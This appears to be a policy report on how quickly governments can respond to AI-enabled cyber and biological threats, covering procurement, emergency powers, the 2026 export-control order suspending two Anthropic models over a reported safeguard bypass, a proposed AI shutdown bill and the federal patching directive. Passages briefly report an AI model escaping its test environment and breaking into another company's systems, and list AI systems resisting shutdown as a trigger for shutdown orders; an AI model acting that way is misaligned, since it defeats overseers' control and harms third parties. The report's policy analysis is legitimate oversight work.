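Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023 to counter China's larger forces with swarms of cheap drones. The department redirected existing money to it rather than wait for the next budget. The first deliveries came in May 2024, about nine months after the announcement, but delivering large numbers was harder. Press reports described drones that were unfinished, unreliable or too expensive to buy in bulk, and trouble with the software meant to make different models work together. Hicks, the program's main sponsor,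 left office in January 2025, before the deadline. The department then moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

Replicator used some of the most flexible contracts available, while the vehicle program relied mainly on a competition among manufacturers. The vehicle program moved faster because it bought a proven design from companies that could expand existing production, and because a defense secretary kept pushing until the vehicles arrived. It also had more than 20 times as much money. Urgent contracting powers are useful when slow contracting delays delivery, but they cannot make an unfinished drone reliable or build a factory.

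Governments are also likely to get defenses against AI-enabled attacks faster when a working product already exists. A company whose monitoring service protects 100 water utilities could probably extend it to 1,000 within months if someone paid, while a company with a promising prototype would first have to finish it, whatever contract it had.

### Reforms in the United States and Britain

In November 2025 the Pentagon announced another reform, aimed mainly at speed. Its strategy puts managers in charge of whole groups of related weapons, so they can shift effort from one weapon to another. It also favors commercial products, fits testing to the size of each program and calls for plans to mature the technology in middle-tier programs. The department is considering a new route that would combine its urgent and middle-tier procedures and use products already on the market to deliver linked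 systems within 24 months of a request.

The results of the new rules are not yet known. GAO's July 2026 assessment mostly covers programs that began under the old rules, and the average delivery time it reports went up. In 2024 and 2025, GAO found that the department was struggling to carry out earlier reforms with the same goal. Staffing could also be a problem, since most of the 48 programs GAO asked about their practices reported trouble with their purchasing workforce and said they were not replacing people who had left.

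The Trump administration is separately rewriting the government-wide purchasing regulations to remove whatever the law does not require. The new part on competition is shorter, but the Congressional Research Service found no substantive change, probably because Congress wrote the exceptions to competition into law. An agency with an urgent need in 2026 therefore has the same grounds for skipping it as before.

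In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence set itself limits of five years to acquire major equipment and three years for digital systems. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 added targets for signing contracts: two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades such as new sensors, and three months for commercial technology such as drones. The government said that large contracts had been taking an average of about six years to sign.

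It is too early to judge most of these targets. Equipment programs that began in mid-2023 have until mid-2028, and the first digital programs reached their deadline only in 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published how many are on schedule. The contract targets also exclude the time from signature to delivery, which can be longer than the time needed to reach a contract. Britain ordered 589 Ajax armored vehicles in 2014 and expected the first in service in 2017. Ministers declared the first group ready in November 2025, and the army stopped using the vehicles later that month after soldiers fell ill from noise and vibration.

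### What went wrong in pandemic buying

In early 2020 governments everywhere needed masks, gowns and ventilators within weeks. By the end of July, Britain had signed £18 billion in pandemic contracts and had awarded £10.5 billion of that without competition, according to the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament. Officials also set up a "high-priority lane" for suppliers recommended by ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. About one in ten companies in that lane got a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others.

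In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the lane was unlawful because it treated suppliers unequally, though it thought the two companies in the case would probably have won contracts anyway. In October 2025 another judge ordered PPE Medpro, which had come through the lane, to repay about £122 million for gowns it had not shown to be sterile.

The health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the £12.1 billion it spent on protective equipment in 2020–21. More than half of the loss came from prices falling after the department had bought at the peak, and some of that was the cost of having masks in April 2020 instead of a year later. Most of the rest came from equipment that was unsuitable for hospitals, unusable or more than the country needed. Better checks might have prevented some of those losses.

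In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed in April 2020 to pay about $35 million for six million masks from a man who had none and later pleaded guilty to fraud. The department owed money only on delivery, so it lost mainly time. Paying on delivery protects public money without slowing the award. The Marine Corps took a similar precaution by testing a few vehicles from each company before placing large orders. Publishing the justification for an urgent contract soon after signing also takes little time and lets outsiders find a bad deal while officials can still cancel it.

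Agencies are again spending heavily under the urgency exception, for reasons that have little to do with disasters. They committed $40.8 billion under it in fiscal year 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and about $3 billion to $5 billion a year from 2023 to 2025. In the first half of fiscal year 2026 they committed $18.4 billion, 92 percent of it by DHS. Agencies have used the exception for a declared emergency at the southern border and for preparations for the country's 250th anniversary.

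The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by limiting the exception to officially declared disasters and emergencies, but warns that this might slow the response to unforeseen threats. The limit would also make the exception harder to use after an evaluation warning, when there may be no attack and no emergency for the president to declare.

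## Emergency powers over AI models, networks and industry

Even an urgent contract needs a seller, money and time for delivery. Officials who only want to stop something can skip most of that if they already have an emergency authority, a legal power to act faster or more broadly once a stated condition is met. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department led a company to take two AI models offline worldwide within hours. No American emergency law can produce a missing defense nearly that fast.

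The powers come from separate statutes, most of them older than modern AI. Officials can send an export-control letter or place a priority order under the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency, but they use both for urgent threats.

| Power | Trigger | Who uses it | When it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | President | Usually the day of the order | One year, renewable |
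| Export-control letter | Unacceptable risk that an item will reach a barred user or use | Commerce Department | On receipt | Until Commerce withdraws it |
| Grid security order | Attack on the power grid, or imminent danger of one | President declares, energy secretary gives orders | Immediately | 15 days, renewable |
| Emergency electricity order | War, power shortage or similar emergency | Energy secretary | Immediately | As long as the emergency; 90 days, renewable, if it conflicts with environmental law |
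| Communications powers | War or threat of war; for radio, also disaster or another national emergency | President | On the president's order | For wired networks, up to six months after the threat ends |
| Defense Production Act priority order | Contract needed for national defense | President, through agencies | Supplier must answer within days, or within hours in an emergency | Until the supplier fills the order |
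| Public health emergency | Serious disease or biological attack | Health secretary | Immediately | 90 days, renewable |
| Emergency use of medical products | Emergency, or significant potential for one | Health secretary declares, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes | On authorization | Until the declaration ends or the FDA withdraws its permission |

### National emergencies and foreign transactions

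Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency by signing a proclamation, without asking Congress. The declaration makes available more than 100 powers in other laws, and the president must name the ones the government will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

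The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the emergency power presidents use most, lets them block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Since 2015 the Treasury has used it to freeze the American assets of foreign hackers, and a freeze takes effect as soon as the Treasury names someone. The Treasury could do the same to a group that used an AI model in an attack. But a freeze does little to a hacker who keeps nothing in the United States, and the law doesn't cover purely domestic transactions.

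Courts have also limited what presidents can do with IEEPA. The law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. The exemption might also cover an AI model's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not allow tariffs, and some justices in the majority relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. A broad IEEPA order on AI would probably face the same argument.

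Declaring an emergency is also much faster than setting up a program under it. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology. The Commerce Department did not use the power this gave it to ban a company's products until June 2024, when it barred new sales of antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

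The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a license to export a particular item. The letter binds the company on receipt, and the department does not publish it. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Congress exempted export controls from the rulemaking and court review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company has fewer grounds to sue than it would over an ordinary rule.

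On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government was concerned about a reported way to bypass the models' safeguards.

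Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

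The government eased the order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and public access resumed the next day.

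In the meantime, according to its own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.

### What the case proves about speed

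The government went from a private report to a binding order in about 24 hours, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). It could move that fast because it needed no new law, money or contract. Anthropic did the work at its own expense, and could do so within hours because the models ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. Such an order could not recall a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded. It also would not affect a comparable foreign model, which is one reason the Lawfare contributors Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser think export controls cannot stop the spread of leading AI systems.

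Lutnick's order restricted foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not separate the two groups on a Friday evening. A company that had already built a way to verify users could have complied with less disruption.

Switching the models back on took 18 days. For the first two weeks, the trusted organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also lost access to it. The shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans, according to the think tank CEPA. It may also have delayed some attackers, but nobody has published evidence of an attack that it prevented. The order did not repair any vulnerable computers, so any protection it gave lasted only until attackers had another model that could do the same work.

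### The dispute over evidence

Anthropic published its objections the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the reported bypass was narrow. It later tested less capable models and found that they could produce the same results. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This account comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake, and the government has not published its own analysis.

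David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call from a rival company's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026).

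The government had a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help people misuse it. But it could have said how severe the problem was and what tests it had done without explaining the technique. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

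Some critics suspected a political motive. President Trump had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in early March. In Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the former administration adviser Dean Ball couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus replied that Anthropic had little reason to complain when a government believed its own claims that its models were dangerous. Within two weeks OpenAI had also gone through government reviews that it called unsustainable, according to Axios, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure.

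Rasser thinks the motive matters less than the missing process. The order began with Amazon researchers' findings, which the company's chief executive reportedly passed to the treasury secretary. No independent body publicly checked the findings before the government acted. Rasser proposes a new agency that could check such a claim within 72 hours and order a temporary remedy, then publish a written decision within 30 days. The remedy could range from a software repair to a full suspension, depending on the danger. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

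### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about items that could reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used that rule to apply restrictions to people from every foreign country, which the law firm called unprecedented.

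It is harder to say what Anthropic would have been exporting. When a user in Canada asks the model a question, the user receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. The government could argue that it was controlling the weights, the dangerous answers or all use of the model. Rozenshtein finds the weights the easiest fit because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. A control on dangerous answers would be more relevant, but it is hard to see why it should block every question from every foreigner.

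Past practice also favors the critics. The department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that a foreign company could copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. It finds this reply weak because the export rules let companies give foreign nationals in the United States a program's finished code, even though a skilled person could sometimes work backward from it to the protected source code.

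Congress also required the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and argued that such letters do not need one.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It argued that no statute gave the department this power and invoked the major questions doctrine. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the point. Without a ruling, officials can try the same letter again, and AI companies can't be sure whether it would be lawful.

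### Requests without legal force

Officials can also ask companies to limit their research voluntarily. On December 3, 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, though they had not broken it (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). One fear among officials was that China would steal the work.

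A request like this needs no statute, published evidence or declared emergency. It can also cover research that no customer has seen, which would be hard to regulate through a license on product access. But a company can refuse. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause in a joint statement on December 5, although they had restricted access to their findings.

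Informal requests are harder to challenge than orders. There is no document to appeal, no expiry date and no public list of what the government has asked for. They may not be entirely voluntary either. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models. After the June letter, companies had good reason to take informal requests seriously.

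### The proposed shutdown power

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let DHS order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. In the announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June.

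The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. These companies would have to maintain a working way to shut the systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, and DHS would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

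The bill would give the government clearer power than the export laws do, along with a route to a federal appeals court. But a warning from an evaluation, such as a test showing that a model could help criminals attack water utilities, would not trigger that power. DHS could give an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Incidents include a system resisting shutdown, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behavior. Based on the published facts, the bypass reported in June probably wouldn't have allowed an order either.

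The sponsors also cited an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill probably would not have covered that breach because it began in a structured test with an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). A separate bill from Moran is better suited to giving warning, though that is only the first step toward stopping a danger. It would make developers report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to an August article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

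The shutdown bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, or the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the bill as dangerous in itself. If the bill passed, CISA would have 90 days to write the rules, but the agency has already missed its deadline for the incident reporting rule by more than a year.

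### Power grids, water and communications

If officials can't stop attackers from using a model, they can order the likely targets to protect themselves. Congress gave the energy secretary this power over the electric grid in 2015, in section 215A of the Federal Power Act. Once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the secretary can give orders to grid operators and power companies without notice or a hearing. The law covers an "imminent danger" of cyberattack as well as an attack in progress.

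The secretary could tell utilities to disconnect certain equipment from the internet or run it by hand. No president appears to have declared such an emergency, so nobody knows how well the orders would work. A warning from an evaluation might not be enough to show that an attack was imminent. Each order lasts 15 days unless the president renews the finding, but a utility may need a year to replace a vulnerable control system.

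The energy secretary has often used an older power, section 202(c), which allows orders to generate, deliver or connect electricity during a shortage. During a winter storm in December 2022, the department approved an emergency request from PJM, the largest grid operator, on the day it arrived. Renewals can keep an order in force much longer than the section's wording suggests. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open and then kept renewing the 90-day order. These orders can keep existing plants running but cannot supply new ones.

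The EPA can issue emergency orders to protect drinking water under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The law covers a "threatened or potential terrorist attack", so it comes closer than most to letting an agency act on a forecast. The EPA must still find that the threat may present an imminent and substantial danger to people's health and that state and local authorities have not acted.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is much blunter. During a war or the threat of one, the president can close wired communications facilities or put them under government control. For radio, a proclaimed disaster or other national emergency is enough. Lawyers disagree about whether the section covers the internet, and no court has settled it. A shutdown would cut off hospitals, banks and the technicians trying to repair the damage, so it would be a poor response to most cyberattacks.

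### Directing industry and medicine

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the government the power to get defenses built. Title I lets the government make a company accept an order and fill it before its other work. Officials can require the company to answer within six hours if a disaster has happened, or within 12 hours if one is imminent. Other parts of the act allow loans and purchases to expand production and let agencies demand information from companies. An executive order once used this last power to make AI developers report their safety tests.

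Most of these powers are temporary. Their last long renewal, passed in 2018, expired on September 30, 2025. It is uncertain whether the powers are in force in December 2026, so officials would have to check before relying on them. A few parts are permanent, including one that lets competitors make agreements to cooperate under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. AI companies could conceivably use such an agreement to share information about ways around their safeguards.

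In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The company had already begun work with Ventec, a small manufacturer that had a finished design. The health department signed a contract worth about $490 million for 30,000 ventilators on April 8, and the companies had built them all by about the end of August. That was fast for a factory, but it still took almost five months and relied on an existing product. The act can give a customer's order priority over others, but it cannot help much when nobody makes the product.

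Grabow (2026), in the Cato Institute essay *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents now use a wartime tool as a general means of intervening in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defense. AI companies have reason to share that concern, because the Pentagon reportedly threatened in February 2026 to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on military terms.

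For biological threats, the health secretary can declare a public health emergency for 90 days at a time. The declaration loosens some rules and allows quicker grants and contracts, but it supplies little new money because its emergency fund has usually been almost empty. Courts can also block emergency measures that public health law does not clearly authorize, as the Supreme Court did in August 2021 when it ended a pandemic ban on evictions.

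A different power lets the FDA permit unapproved tests, drugs and vaccines. The health secretary can activate it when there is a "significant potential" for an emergency, so it is better suited than most emergency powers to acting on a warning. The secretary can also protect manufacturers from many lawsuits when there is a credible risk of a future emergency. Officials could take both steps within days of a test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

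The COVID-19 pandemic showed that legal authorization may accomplish little by itself. On February 4, 2020, the health secretary allowed the FDA to authorize tests for emergency use, and the FDA authorized the government's own test for the virus. But the test kits had a flaw, and most state laboratories could not use them until the end of the month. In December the FDA authorized the first vaccine after a three-week review, but its makers had spent most of the year developing and testing it.

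### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 is broader than any single American power. If an emergency has happened or is about to happen, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including taking property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Disruption of energy, money or communications counts as damage to human welfare. Ministers must also show that existing laws are inadequate or too slow.

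Britain's emergency regulations can take effect immediately, but they lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days. They cannot ban strikes, impose military service or change the Human Rights Act. Ministers could probably use them to make a company cut off a dangerous model in Britain, but could not control its use elsewhere. No government has used these powers. In March 2020 ministers instead asked Parliament to pass a new law on COVID-19, which it did in six days.

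The European Union has no general emergency power of this kind, because its member states are responsible for their own national security. Under Article 122 of the main EU treaty, the Council, which represents their governments, can adopt economic measures without the Parliament's approval. In 2022 it turned a proposal on cutting gas use into law in 16 days. Since May 2026 another law has let the Council declare an emergency in the EU's internal market for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then ask companies to prioritize orders for critical goods.

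Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has given the Commission a more direct power over AI models. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, and if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

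Unlike the American shutdown bill, the AI Act lets a regulator act on a test result before anyone is hurt. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, though the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. If the Commission had acted in June under its normal procedure, Anthropic would have seen the case against its models about two weeks before any restriction, and anyone misusing the models could have continued during that time. The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model yet, so it is unknown how quickly it would act in practice.

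## The United States response to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

The American response to Claude Mythos Preview is the best available test of how fast a government moves after an evaluation warning. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and 64 days later CISA ordered federal agencies to repair dangerous software flaws faster. Agencies do not have to meet the new deadlines until December 7, eight months after the announcement, and almost three-quarters of that time comes after the order.

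| Date | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic announces the model and restricts access | 0 |
| April 21 | News report that CISA has no access | 14 |
| May 4 | News report that officials are considering a three-day repair deadline | 27 |
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases a model of the same class to the public | 63 |
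| June 10 | CISA issues its patching directive, BOD 26-04 | 64 |
| July 2 | Most of the executive order's tasks fall due | 86 |
| July 14 | White House launches the vulnerability clearinghouse | 98 |
| August 1 | Voluntary review of AI models falls due | 116 |
| December 7 | Repair deadlines start for agencies, and new rules for cloud suppliers | 244 |
| March 7, 2027 | Grace period for cloud suppliers ends | 334 |

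### The first eight weeks

Anthropic kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access so they could repair their own systems. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. In testing, the model found serious flaws in nearly every operating system, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*.

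The warning reached the government quickly because Anthropic itself briefed CISA and NIST. Within about a week, Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, was leading the administration's response. Detection and escalation, which Wasil and colleagues worried about in 2024, therefore took days at most.

Officials took longer to get the model itself. On April 21, Axios reported that more than 40 organizations had access but CISA did not. The NSA was using the model even though its parent, the Department of Defense, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Commerce Department's testing body was reportedly evaluating it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Axios could not establish why CISA lacked access. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce since early 2025 and was in the middle of that spring's funding lapse. Its nominee for director had waited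 more than a year for the Senate to act.

CISA's lack of access mattered because water utilities, power companies and other operators often look to the agency for advice on what to fix first. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that meetings with industry usually waste time unless staff turn them into policy and ask operators what would work. In his view, the administration needed the agencies it had been cutting.

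### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 56 days after the announcement. The tasks due within 30 days included CISA's directives, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and prioritizing the defense of the military's networks. Officials had 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and the voluntary review of new models. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

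On June 5, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the national security agencies to work with AI companies to give agency staff the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Civilian agencies got no comparable promise. The June 2 order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate. Six weeks earlier, Axios had reported that CISA had none itself.

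The order supplied no money, so agencies had to carry out its tasks, including the clearinghouse, with existing funds. The White House budget office had 30 days to check whether any existing grant program had money left for AI tools that find software flaws. Meanwhile, the administration was asking Congress to cut CISA's budget. The order also gave agencies no new powers over companies, and its text in the Federal Register rules out any mandatory license or approval for releasing an AI model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that this would leave a gap if a major developer declined to take part.

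The order probably did little to speed up the patching directive, which CISA issued eight days later. Cairncross and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, were already discussing three-day deadlines by May 4, according to *CISA Weighs Cutting Deadlines to Fix Digital Flaws Amid Worries Over AI* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. A 2014 law had already given CISA the power to issue such directives, so it did not need to wait for the president.

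### How the patching directive works

Binding Operational Directive 26-04 updates two older directives on patching known flaws. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack on unpatched machines. Attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong with the old software, and a capable model can do much of that work for them.

Agencies rank each flaw by asking four questions, which the law firm Covington sets out on its blog Inside Privacy:

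1. Can outsiders reach the affected system over the internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would a successful attack give full control of the system or only part of it?

CISA's directive gives federal civilian agencies three, 14 or 60 days to fix a flaw, depending on the risk, or lets them wait until the system's next major upgrade. The three-day deadline applies when attackers are already using an automatable flaw to take full control of an exposed system, according to Executive Gov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Before the directive, CISA had typically given agencies three weeks to fix a flaw in its catalog, and more recently about two.

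If criminals are using such a flaw in the gateway that an agency's staff use to work from home, the agency has three days to repair the gateway, switch it off or take it off the internet. Taking it offline changes the answer to the first question and may give the agency more time for the repair. A minor flaw in an internal records system that nobody has attacked could probably wait for the next upgrade. Letting agencies postpone minor repairs frees staff for urgent ones, which makes a three-day deadline more realistic. But Kecia Hoyt of the security firm Flashpoint told Reuters that three days is "simply impossible for some environments," because technicians often have to test a repair before installing it.

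In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair, since repairing a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it. CISA's guidance recommends applying critical repairs within 24 hours of a flaw entering the catalog and finishing a report on the investigation within 72 hours.

The second question makes the ranking depend partly on past attacks. A flaw that a model found last week ranks lower if nobody has used it, even if the same model could write a working attack in hours. The directive is therefore better suited to stopping attackers who reuse known flaws than those who find new ones. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, called the directive "an initial step" when he presented it to reporters, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*.

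The directive covers the systems of federal civilian agencies, including those that companies run for them. A contractor has to follow it only if its contract requires that, though agencies must review their contracts for any needed changes, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The professional association AFCEA reported that CISA only "strongly encouraged" states, cities and operators of critical infrastructure to do the same, so the directive does not legally bind hospitals or water utilities.

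Agencies had until August 7 to update their policies and have until December 7 to start meeting the repair deadlines. The three-day window that made headlines in June therefore becomes binding about six months after those reports.

Companies that sell cloud services to the government face the same date through FedRAMP, which certifies those services. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) moved its new rules on software flaws up from June 2027 to December 7, 2026, and moved the end of the grace period up by almost ten months. It could do this because it had published a draft of the rules in August 2025 and had already tested them with suppliers. After March 7, 2027, it will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't comply, whereas CISA has no comparable penalty for agencies.

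On June 9, the day before CISA issued the directive, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview with strong safeguards. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 interrupted public access until July 1.

The June 9 release makes 63 days a reasonable low estimate of the warning time. It did not prove that anyone could use the model for an attack, because the safeguards may have stopped most attempts. Fielding time for the patching deadlines will be at least 244 days, nearly four times as long.

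### The clearinghouse and the review of new models

The White House launched the clearinghouse, which it named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days late. It is meant to check flaws reported by government and industry and to decide which are most urgent. According to the White House (2026), it had already begun receiving reports.

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make one. At its launch, the administration had not announced which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the information, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Protection matters because a list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power companies would be very useful to a thief. The system was not open to the public, and the law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* found it unclear who would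 have access.

Companies also have legal reasons to hold back. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank that reports its flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Security experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide which repairs to make first, according to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026).

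The framework for voluntary review of new models was due on August 1. Officials reportedly finished it in early August, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counted it as the last action the order required. That suggests agencies completed the order's other tasks, but outsiders can't easily check the classified test or the work on military networks. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

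The review may also be less voluntary than the order promised. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system in practice, with no public rules. The center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the conditions and give courts a role.

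There is also a dispute over who should judge the models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the order gave the main role to the NSA and cyber defense officials and only a supporting role to NIST, which houses the government's established testing body. The arrangement did have one advantage for speed, because the NSA already had the model in April.

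### Whether the orders led to repairs

The new repair deadlines have not started, so nobody can measure compliance yet, but the record of earlier directives is discouraging. In December 2024, CISA gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt a set of secure settings for their cloud software, such as requiring more than a password to log in. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and that 78 still fell short in February 2026, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026).

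The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. Agencies are legally required to follow them, but CISA cannot fine an agency or cut its budget. An earlier directive on flaws that attackers were already using also set no penalty for agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

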